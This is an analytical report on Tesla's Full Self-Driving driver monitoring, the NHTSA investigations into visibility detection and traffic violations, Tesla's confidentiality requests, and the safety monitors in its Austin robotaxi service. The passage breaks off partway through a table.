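1. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, the touchscreen displays "Please pay attention to the road". The message disappears when the driver looks back.
2. If the driver repeatedly ignores this message or the prompts to turn the wheel, the warnings escalate.
3. If the driver ignores those as well, the car disables its self-driving features for the rest of the drive.
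4. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and pulls over.

Tesla gives no times for these steps, so a driver cannot learn from the manual how many seconds of looking at a phone will trigger a warning, or how long the car will keep driving without a response. The times may vary, since Tesla writes in the Article 39 filing that the escalation "adapts to driving context and driver behavior". The filing leaves the details to a separate report on driver monitoring that Tesla submitted with the application.

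Tesla also describes the last step in two ways. According to the manual, the car pulls over. According to the filing, it makes a "controlled slowdown to a complete stop", which could mean stopping in a traffic lane, a serious danger on a highway at night. In either case, some software has to steer while the driver is unresponsive, and Tesla does not say which. If it is the driving network, the last safeguard against a sleeping driver depends on the same software the driver was supposed to supervise.

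Tesla calls a forced shutdown at step 3 a "strikeout". After five strikeouts, the car loses FSD and Autosteer, Tesla's older lane-steering function, for a week. Traffic-aware cruise control and the active safety features keep working. Strikeouts are counted per car, so one driver's lapses count against everyone who uses it. Taking over voluntarily does not count as a strikeout. Tesla also threatens a permanent ban for using a device designed to fool the monitoring.

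A strikeout expires after three and a half days if the car does not receive another before then. A driver who gets one every three days would reach the limit of five on the twelfth day after the first. A driver who gets one every four days would never have more than one on record, and could collect about 90 a year without a suspension. The count also depends on the camera, because a lapse that the monitoring system misses does not become a strikeout.

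### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

When Tesla introduced Autopilot, it monitored drivers only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. Cristovao puts the interval between checks at around 30 to 60 seconds, though Tesla changed it over the years. At 65 mph, a car covers about 1.7 kilometers in a minute.

Tesla first activated the cabin camera in June 2020 to capture images and a short video just before a collision, Teslarati reported. In 2021 Tesla began using it to check whether drivers were watching the road or holding a device, according to Electrek. The release notes for FSD Beta 10.6 from that year, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, set the limit at three forced disengagements before suspension. Tesla had raised the limit to five by version 12.4.2 in 2024, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*.

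Teslarati reported that version 12.4 also made the camera the primary monitor and removed the routine steering-wheel prompts. Before then, drivers could avoid the prompts only through workarounds or a hidden setting nicknamed "Elon mode".

Tesla's written rules changed more slowly than its software. In its April 2025 manual for the Model S, Tesla still called FSD a "hands-on feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. For about a year, then, the manual required something the software no longer routinely checked. By May 2026, Tesla asked drivers only to "remain attentive and be ready to take over at all times". For Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020, Tesla still required hands on the wheel in August 2026, and the corresponding paragraph leaves out the sentence about the cabin camera. Those cars probably still rely on steering-wheel torque to monitor the driver.

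Tesla's public statements went further than its manuals. In a 2025 letter, NHTSA cited a statement of 8 August 2025 that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and another, two days later, that a further update would bring fewer attention prompts. The agency was concerned about a new function that recommended switching the system on when the driver might not be capable of continuous supervision. It also objected that the function implied the car could drive safely without that supervision, which Level 2 systems require. NHTSA asked Tesla whether the function was connected to the two statements.

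In December 2025, someone asked Musk whether drivers could text while using FSD. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", he replied, according to Digital Trends, which noted that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. The remark suggests that the software tolerated some phone use in slow or light traffic, which would fit warnings that adapt to conditions. But Musk did not say what the software does, and a remark on social media is weak evidence of when it warns drivers. In the July 2026 manual, Tesla still forbids handheld devices and says that detecting one triggers a reminder to pay attention. Tesla may delay that reminder in some situations.

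In Europe, Tesla has moved in the opposite direction, with earlier warnings and a hands-on rule above 130 km/h since November 2026.

### The 2023 recall and the follow-up query

NHTSA had already concluded that an earlier version of this monitoring was too weak. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. Eleven crashes at scenes marked by cones, flares or warning lights prompted the investigation, which covered about 765,000 cars.

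The investigation led to a recall of 2,031,220 American vehicles in December 2023, on the ground that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. According to Digital Trends, the remedy, an over-the-air update:

- made the visual alerts more prominent;
- simplified switching Autosteer on and off;
- added checks on the driver;
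- allowed Tesla to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

An over-the-air recall can reach nearly every car within weeks, but a high completion rate shows only that the cars received the new software. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The agency cited crashes in cars that had the update and its own tests of updated cars. Those tests make the query stronger evidence than crash reports alone, because NHTSA could observe the prompts directly instead of reconstructing what a driver had been doing.

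The query does not appear to have produced a public result. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to October 2026 lists its opening but no outcome, although the timeline could have missed a closure. The recall concerned Autosteer, so NHTSA's findings do not automatically apply to FSD. But the two products share the strikeout system, and in the year NHTSA opened its query, Tesla removed most of the steering-wheel prompts from FSD. FSD has since relied mainly on the camera to check whether drivers are paying enough attention.

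### What exemptions 1 to 3 would allow

Tesla asks European regulators to accept the same shift. UN Regulation 171 treats hands on the wheel as part of supervision. Exemptions 1 and 2, which Tesla requests, would let its cars stop asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, on highways and other roads, "provided visual monitoring of the driver is possible". They would also let the car start maneuvers itself, such as a lane change to pass a truck.

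The camera is probably the better sensor for checking attention, since a driver's eyes reveal more than a slight force on the wheel. But drivers can recover from a sudden error faster with their hands on the wheel. If the car swerves toward a barrier, a driver holding the wheel can resist at once, while an equally attentive driver with hands in their lap needs a moment to reach it. None of the monitoring studies in Tesla's filing measures how long drivers take to regain control.

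Exemption 3 is the more radical request. The regulation normally bars the system from starting its own maneuvers when it detects that the driver is not paying attention. If a driver is reading a message when the car comes up behind a slow truck, the car would have to stay behind the truck until the driver looked up. Under exemption 3, it may change lanes while the warning is still on the screen.

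The exemption may make the car safer when it has to leave a lane that is about to end or go around a stopped vehicle, because moving may be safer than waiting for the driver. But Tesla does not limit the exemption to necessary maneuvers, so it would also cover an optional lane change to gain a few seconds, made when the driver is least able to notice a motorcycle that the network has missed. Monitoring could still warn the driver and eventually stop the car, but it could no longer limit what the network does in the meantime.

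### The lane-change figures

Tesla's main evidence for exemptions 1 to 3 is Study 3. In one part, Tesla counted every lane change that Hardware 4 cars made on FSD in North America from 6 October to 5 December 2025. It then checked whether the monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before each one.

| Road type | Lane changes | With any monitoring warning | With an eyes-on-road request |
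|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 220.4 million | 4.8 million (2.2%) | 1.3 million (0.6%) |
| Other roads | 292.8 million | 8.2 million (2.8%) | 1.8 million (0.6%) |
| Total | 513.2 million | 13.0 million (2.5%) | 3.1 million (0.6%) |

Tesla concludes that distraction during these maneuvers is "exceptionally rare". One lane change in 40 is a small share, but it amounts to about 213,000 a day. A "monitoring warning" in this study is a request either to look at the road or to put hands on the wheel. Subtracting one column from the other leaves about 9.9 million lane changes with only a hands-on request. According to the North American manual, that request appears when the camera lacks a clear view of the hands and arms. Three quarters of the warnings may therefore have more to do with the camera's view than with distraction.

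In another part of the study, Tesla compared FSD and manual lane changes made from 6 October to 26 November in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. It counted 42 minor collisions in 377 million lane changes with FSD, about one in 9 million, and 1,686 in 500 million manual ones, about one in 300,000. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off an airbag. Tesla counted no major collisions during lane changes with FSD.

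That large gap is good evidence that lane changes on FSD with a human supervisor rarely end in a crash. However, exemption 3 concerns lane changes without an attentive supervisor. Drivers can cancel a bad lane change by steering, and each collision they prevent this way improves FSD's record. To support the exemption, Tesla would need to compare lane changes that followed a warning with those that did not. It has the data, including 13 million lane changes that followed a warning, but it does not report how many of the 42 collisions followed one.

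Tesla also used the camera to study where drivers look in the five seconds before the car crosses a lane line. The sample was 28,307 lane changes by its European engineering cars, 16,013 of them on FSD and the rest manual. Tesla counted the drivers who glanced at least once at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the screen.

| Direction | FSD | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 92.4% | 90.7% |
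| Right | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency". The evidence is weaker than that because the drivers were trained to supervise FSD, and complacency is mainly a concern with ordinary owners after months of uneventful trips. Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results, but it reported those results in a separate document.

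Counting glances at the screen as safety checks is also generous. Drivers on FSD have good reason to check what the software has detected, but they may be looking at the music or the map instead. In a left-hand-drive car the screen is to the driver's right, so glances at it could account for part of the ten-point advantage on right lane changes.

### The fatigue figures

In Study 4, Tesla compared how often the monitoring system detected fatigue during manual driving and during FSD use on North American highways in 2025. The system recorded 2,744 events in 2.05 million manual miles, or one every 750 miles, and 701 events in 1.58 million FSD miles, or one every 2,250 miles. The FSD rate was one third of the manual rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 36%.

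The interval is narrow, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. How Tesla selected the miles is a bigger concern. It used about 0.13% of the highway miles it reports for FSD in 2025 and less than 0.02% of the manual highway miles, and does not explain how it chose them.

Tesla's software may also have tested the two groups differently. When Tesla introduced its drowsiness warning, it worked only with Autopilot off, after at least ten minutes above 65 km/h, according to Teslarati. Tesla's European manual, quoted by Electrek, said the function used both facial characteristics and "driving behavior". A tired person who is steering may drift within the lane, which gives the software another sign of fatigue. With FSD steering, the car stays centered however sleepy the driver is, so the same fatigue could produce fewer detections. Tesla must have changed the function since, because it now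 reports fatigue events with FSD on, but it does not confirm that the criteria are the same in both groups.

Drivers' choices could also distort the comparison. If a tired driver gets a warning and responds by switching on FSD, the event counts against manual driving. This is a realistic possibility, because NHTSA has complained about a function that recommended FSD to drivers who might be unable to supervise it.

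This evidence does not prove that FSD makes drivers more tired. Not having to steer may well reduce fatigue on a long trip, as Tesla argues. But boredom can also make people sleepy, and counts of fatigue detected by the camera cannot separate the two effects unless the camera detects fatigue equally well with FSD on and off.

### What the monitoring system cannot count

The same problem affects the 2.5% figure in Study 3. The share of lane changes with a warning depends on how often drivers are distracted, how often the system notices and how often it warns an attentive driver by mistake. Leaving false alarms aside, a warning rate of 2.5% could mean any of the following:

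- drivers were distracted before 2.5% of lane changes, and the system caught every case;
- drivers were distracted before 5%, and it caught half;
- drivers were distracted before 25%, and it caught one in ten.

Tesla's count is the same in all three cases, although the first would support its argument and the last would be alarming. Weaker monitoring can improve the count. If Tesla allowed longer glances at a phone before warning the driver, the warning rate would fall and drivers would seem more attentive. Software also needs time to decide that a driver is distracted, so someone who looked down two seconds before a lane change may never appear in the data.

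Finding out what the system misses requires a separate check of whether drivers were paying attention. Researchers could have people label a random sample of cabin video without seeing the software's output. Or they could film volunteers who look away, hold a phone or close their eyes on cue, and time the warnings.

Regulators have come closest to this. NHTSA tested cars with the recall remedy. RDW ran its own tests of the European version and, according to EVWire, reviewed 1.8 million km of driving data. RDW has not published its criteria or results. Study 3's warning counts come from the North American monitoring system, so they don't describe the roughly 70,000 European owners who were using FSD by mid-2026.

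AMCI Testing, a vehicle evaluation company, ran a well-known independent road test of FSD's driving in 2024. Although the test didn't cover driver monitoring, David Stokols, the head of AMCI Testing's parent company, told InsideEVs that getting "close to foolproof, yet falling short" creates an "insidious and unsafe operator complacency issue".

Videos of sleeping drivers are cruder evidence, but they come from outside the monitoring system. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers and asked the Department of Transportation whether the camera works through sunglasses. Owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

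Videos of drivers asleep in Teslas rarely show how long the driver had been asleep, what warnings the car had given or even which system was on. Some are stunts, and InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* describes one video of a napping driver as partly a stunt. The videos can't show how often the monitoring fails, but if even one shows a driver who slept through a long stretch with FSD on, the monitoring failed at its most important task.

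### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had blocked four lanes with cones and flares after a crash that had killed a 19-year-old man about an hour earlier. The Tesla hit a parked Dodge Charger patrol car with two officers inside. Both officers suffered serious injuries, and the Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, had minor injuries.

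The driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. His admission that he was asleep is the more credible claim, because it exposes him to blame and he had little reason to invent it. Saying that FSD was driving may shift some of the blame to Tesla.

Dashcam video, which the CHP released two days later, confirms the collision. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, and the CHP had not released the car's model or software version, according to Digital Trends. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* noted that the CHP did not say whether the system had been on throughout. A week after the crash, the police had not disclosed whether the car gave any warnings or the driver responded to them, and had announced no fine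 or charges, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026).

If the driver's account is accurate, the network, emergency braking and driver monitoring all failed to prevent the crash. The monitoring system may not have recognized that he was asleep, in which case no warnings would have started, or it may have recognized this too late. At 65 mph a car travels 29 meters per second, so if the system needed 20 seconds to go from the first warning to the start of a stop, the car would cover almost 600 meters. The car's logs could show which happened and whether emergency braking acted before the impact.

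The crash resembles those that led NHTSA to open its Autopilot investigation in 2021, as well as one in Fullerton, California, in June 2024. There, a Tesla hit a police car protecting the scene of a fatal crash with its emergency lights on and flares on the road. An officer jumped out of the way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024), the driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode. The police did not confirm whether that meant Autopilot or FSD. If it was Autopilot, the Fullerton crash came six months after the recall meant to prevent such misuse.

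Federal records may not settle what happened in Fairfield. On 18 November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that NHTSA filings list three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged, but that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. Even if Tesla's report to NHTSA covers what the cabin camera detected that night in Fairfield, the public may never see that part.

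## What federal defect investigations reveal about visibility checks and traffic violations

Tesla's degradation detection software is meant to recognize when glare, fog, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras' view and to warn the driver, who may not notice the problem even when paying attention. NHTSA has been investigating whether the software works since October 2024. In October 2025, the agency opened a second investigation, into cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes with FSD engaged. Both investigations cover customers' cars, while the school-zone petition concerns robotaxis.

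NHTSA publishes its letters to Tesla and short summaries of each case, but Tesla asks the agency to keep its answers confidential. Much of what the public knows about degradation detection therefore comes from NHTSA's questions.

### What degradation detection has to do

At Level 2 the driver decides whether conditions suit the system. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla about four crashes in poor visibility, the agency suspected that the drivers had not known this was their job. Degradation detection can take over part of it, in four steps:

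1. It recognizes that something has reduced what the cameras can see.
2. It judges whether the loss is serious enough to affect the driving.
3. It warns the driver early enough for the driver to act.
4. It lets the network keep driving, slows the car or hands over control.

NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot correct by itself. Ordinary rain and darkness usually don't count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The camera can also compensate for some bright light by changing its exposure.

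The warning has to come before visibility drops, unless the software slows the car by itself. Suppose a car on FSD enters a dust cloud at 65 mph, with visibility down to 60 meters. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers about 44 meters before braking, and hard braking takes another 47, for a total of about 91 meters. If a stopped truck appears 60 meters ahead, an alert at the edge of the cloud comes too late for the driver to stop. To stop in time, the car would have to be doing less than about 49 mph.

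In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to break this timing down into how long the system takes to recognize a condition after it comes into view, to decide whether to keep driving, to alert the driver and then to disengage. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize at all, and whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over control. In thick fog, handing over control is a poor remedy by itself, because the driver may see no better than the cameras.

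### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. Tesla reported them under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA's opening summary, estimated that the investigation covered 2,410,002 vehicles.

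NHTSA first described the problem as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure of degradation detection to recognize a degraded state and warn the driver. A Level 2 car that drives badly in fog may still be acceptable if it warns the driver in time, so NHTSA was now investigating the supervisory layer more than the driving.

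On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. The agency's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

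If the driving network misses a car in glare but degradation detection detects the glare, the driver still has a chance to brake. In these crashes, both failed at once. Both depend on the same cameras, and a camera blinded by glare still produces an image, so software has to distinguish bright, empty sky from road washed out by the sun.

Crash investigations cannot show how often degradation detection fails, because a timely warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash report. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

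NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla reported the fatal visibility crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later.

The engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), about 794,000 more than the preliminary evaluation. An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

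### The updates Tesla described

Tesla developed degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It sent the function to existing cars as a software update. On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, Tesla began developing a new version. The timing suggests that the report prompted the work, though NHTSA does not draw that conclusion.

These dates also show that degradation detection existed before the end-to-end network and that Tesla kept it after introducing the network. The fatal crash happened before Tesla released version 12 to customers, so the older software was driving. Tesla was still improving degradation detection in mid-2024, after version 12 had taken over driving on city streets.

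According to Tesla's analysis, the new version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and Tesla apparently expects it would have made no difference in the other six.

Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. A camera normally processes its sensor's light measurements into a picture, which can wash out detail in very bright areas. Photon counting seems to mean giving the network the raw measurements instead. This could help with glare, unless the light is so strong that the sensor reaches its maximum. It would help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

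NHTSA wrote in March that it did not know when "the update" had gone out or which cars had it. "The update" may mean photon counting, which the preceding sentence discusses, rather than the work Tesla began in June 2024. In July the agency asked Tesla which hardware and FSD versions use photon counting and whether each crashed car had either update. An owner therefore cannot tell from the public record which version of degradation detection their car has.

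### A failsafe with a threshold

In the July letter, NHTSA named two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asked for the size of the training and test datasets, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct and false detections, and the "classification threshold / cutoff point".

These questions are consistent with a learned classifier, a network that scores how degraded the camera images are. Other software would trigger a failsafe if the score exceeded the threshold. The word "Legacy" suggests that the Ranker replaced the older component, though NHTSA does not say so.

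The names are better evidence than a file name in firmware, because the agency wrote its questions after reading Tesla's earlier answers and treated the components as real updates. But the letter does not show how the components connect to the driving network. The classifier could be a separate network or an extra output of the driving network. An extra output would be more likely than a separate network to fail in the same situations as the driving network.

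Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad conditions. If the cameras were badly degraded in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, 100,000 minutes would include 100 bad ones. A detector that caught 95% of those and raised a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes would produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 70 of the bad minutes. Drivers would find the second detector less annoying and might take its alarms more seriously, but it would miss 30 bad minutes instead of five.

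NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and the braking they cause, and whether those changes had led to more missed detections. It also asked whether Tesla had changed the thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla believed photon counting let the cameras see through glare, it might have made the failsafe less sensitive to glare. That would be a mistake if photon counting worked less well than Tesla thought.

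NHTSA also stated that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away can hear a chime but will probably miss a yellow message on the screen. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent alerts less irritating. The agency asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

Without an alert, drivers have to judge the system's limits from what Tesla has told them. In the letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have less reason to take over when the sun is low.

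According to Smart Cities Dive, NHTSA asked Tesla in May 2025, in connection with the visibility investigation, how it would evaluate its planned robotaxis. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its degradation detection would have to slow or stop the car or call on a remote employee.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for the question about false alarms to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to compile studies of whether its changes had worked (NHTSA, 2026). The agency does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall since then.

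### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA opened the traffic-violation investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. The opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. It groups most of the reports by maneuver, and the groups overlap because some reports allege more than one violation.

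| Alleged behavior | Crash reports from Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misreading the signal | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

In the six red-light crashes, the car entered the intersection against the signal and collided with other vehicles. Four caused injuries. At least some of the cars appeared to have stopped completely before driving into the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

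By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, 80 in total, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The total rose 38% from 58, not 60% as Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reported. NHTSA did not update the number of injuries. The increase doesn't prove that violations became more common, because news of an investigation encourages owners to complain.

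These reports also can't be used to calculate a violation rate. There is usually no report when a car runs a red light on an empty street, and the calculation would require the miles driven with FSD engaged, which the agency has asked Tesla to provide.

Tesla was slow to provide the data. It told NHTSA that 8,313 records still needed manual review and that it could process about 300 a day, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January. Tesla expected to prepare detailed data on ten incidents a week. NHTSA granted further extensions, including another partial one on 20 March. The agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed the investigation since.

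### Whether the driver could have stopped it

NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic laws, but it is investigating whether some of FSD's maneuvers are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". If so, even a driver who is watching the road would be a weaker supervisory layer than the Level 2 label implies.

To stop gently at a red light from 45 mph, the car has to start braking about 67 meters before the line. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard must notice the problem about 53 meters before the line. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes at the usual point therefore has less than a second to decide that it won't stop.

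Starting from a stop may be no easier to supervise. A car accelerating at 2 meters per second squared covers its first 10 meters in about three seconds, and the driver may have relaxed because the car had already stopped for the light.

### What running a red light proves

A car that runs a red light may still have software that checks for red lights. If the checker shares the driving network's misreading of the light, it will approve the command to proceed.

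Suppose that without any checker FSD would make 100 red-light errors. In 60 it misreads the light, and in 40 it recognizes red but drives on. A checker that relies on FSD's reading of the light could stop only the 40, so at least 60 violations would remain. An independent checker that caught 95% of the errors would leave five. Outsiders would see cars running red lights with either checker or with none.

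To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator has to compare how the car read the light with what it planned to do.

| How the car read the light | What it planned | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| It misread red as green | To go | Nothing about whether a checker exists, because one using the same reading would have approved |
| It read a green signal meant for another lane | To go | Little, unless the checker matches signals to lanes separately |
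| It read red correctly | To go | No working veto acted on that reading; it was missing, switched off or faulty |
| It read red correctly | To stop | The fault arose after the plan, or the driver pressed the accelerator |

NHTSA asked for almost exactly these data. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the system classified the signal, what it displayed, what it planned and what the driver did. If the answers became public, they would be among the best available evidence about a check on the driving network.

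The existing reports support only the conclusion that no effective independent veto kept the car out of the intersection in the six crashes. They don't prove that the car has no rule-checking code. The cases in which a car stopped and then drove on are the most suggestive, because the software had apparently found some reason to stop. It may then have started following another lane's green light. A simple rule against leaving a standstill while the car's own signal is red would have prevented the crash only if the software still read that signal correctly.

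The repeated incidents in Joppa suggest a systematic cause, such as an unusual arrangement of the lights, because random errors would rarely recur at one intersection. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there, but it did not describe the action, which could have been a map correction, additional training or a restriction on where FSD may drive.

A map could provide information that is partly independent of the cameras. NHTSA asked how the system resolves conflicts between its map and what the cameras detect. If the map contained a traffic light that the cameras had missed, the car could slow down. But a stored map doesn't show a light's current color, so it wouldn't help if the cameras misread it.

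NHTSA also asked how a feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" works, and included it in the investigation as "related" to FSD. This confirms that Tesla has a named function for obeying traffic lights, but not that the function runs separately while FSD is driving.

The investigation includes FSD Beta, and some Beta versions used the hand-written planner. NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident but has not published a breakdown. Until it does, nobody can attribute all the violations to the end-to-end network.

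### What the confidential answers hide

Tesla's answers would settle many of these points, but the company has asked NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a company lawyer asked that all the marked material in its first answer about visibility stay confidential "in perpetuity". According to the letter, the material includes detailed explanations of FSD's capability in reduced visibility, an internal assessment of a crash or other field incident, and an analysis of how effective FSD is. Tesla made a similar request for data on 22 incidents in December 2025, and another for eight incidents on 9 March 2026, nine days before the upgrade (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

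Tesla's practice of requesting confidentiality predates both investigations. In 2021, it requested confidentiality for its entire response in the Autopilot investigation that later led to the Autosteer recall, according to Carrier Management (2021).

US freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. Tesla relies on a 2019 Supreme Court decision under which information qualifies if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company requesting confidentiality must submit a full version and a redacted public one, and NHTSA's lawyers decide whether to grant the request.

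Tesla argues that disclosure would let competitors improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to "smear Tesla's brand". The first argument is reasonable for training data and detection methods, which are expensive to develop. It is weaker for the timing of a warning, which any owner can measure, and for a list of cars with the improved degradation detection, which drivers have good reason to want.

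NHTSA's questions reveal some of what Tesla redacted, but some are stronger evidence than others. The agency states as fact that Tesla removed a chime. Its request for a count of "non-driver-facing" alerts is weaker evidence that the car records degradation without telling the driver, because the agency may only be allowing for that possibility.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented crashes, but it could also be a joke or refer to a study of old radar data. NHTSA has asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind the document, and for an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

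## Human safety monitors in the Austin robotaxi service

Tesla opened its ride-hailing service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in each car. Robotaxi passengers have no duty to watch the road, so Tesla could not rely on driver monitoring. Over the following year or so, it moved monitors to the driver's seat when it added highways, had employees follow some taxis in other cars, and then removed the monitors from most of the fleet.

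### Where and when the cars could drive

Most of the first riders were investors, analysts and influencers invited by Tesla, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (2025). The cars were Model Ys, and for the first two months they stayed on surface streets at lower speeds. For much of the first year the service ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

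Tesla described a much wider operational design domain that August. The *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), Tesla's guide for police and fire crews, lists all public roads, from freeways to rural roads, as well as parking garages and car washes. The cars can drive at any hour and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. Tesla excludes flooding, heavy rain, snowy or icy roads and hurricane-strength winds.

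Tesla chose which streets and hours to offer, so the service was narrower than the system's stated abilities. These limits are probably hard, since a booking system can refuse a ride outside the map or after closing time regardless of what the driving network would do. Tesla can also shrink the map at short notice. If emergency services report a closed road, Tesla blocks the area within 1,000 feet for about an hour.

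Weather limits are harder to enforce. Tesla can stop accepting rides when forecasters expect a storm. But a car already on the road in extreme weather is supposed to pull over and park, which requires it to recognize the conditions. NHTSA is investigating similar recognition failures in customers' cars. A monitor on board could notice fog even if the software did not.

### What a monitor in the passenger seat could do

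During the first two months, the monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger ready on a button that would stop the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Monitors could also ask remote staff for help when a car got stuck. Opening a door may also have stopped the car, because Tesla says the car leaves autonomous mode and parks when a cabin door opens or a passenger unbuckles. But Tesla recommends this to emergency crews as a way to keep a car from moving, and doesn't explain what would happen if the car were already driving at speed.

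The monitor had no pedals or steering wheel within easy reach. At 35 mph, a car covers about 16 meters per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 9 meters per second squared, stops in about 37 meters. A monitor with a finger already on the button might react in one second. If the button also triggers hard braking, the car stops in about 29 meters. If it triggers a moderate stop, at 3 meters per second squared, the car needs about 56 meters. Tesla does not appear to have published how hard the car brakes when the button is pressed.

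A stop button also cannot correct some driving errors. On the first day of service, Tesla investor Rob Maurer filmed his robotaxi hesitating at an intersection, entering a lane for oncoming traffic and crossing a double yellow line to reach a turn lane. Pressing the button could have left the car stopped in the oncoming lane, whereas a driver could have steered back. In another video, by the author Ed Niedermeyer, a robotaxi braked hard after passing police vehicles that were not in its path. A driver can override needless braking by pressing the accelerator, but a stop button would only bring the car to a halt.

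The arrangement suited slow city streets, where a car can stop in a short distance and stopping is usually safe. Monitors had an advantage over most customers because watching the car was their job, but they were still prone to automation complacency.

### From the passenger seat to an empty car

| Date | Where the employee was | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Front passenger seat | Austin surface streets |
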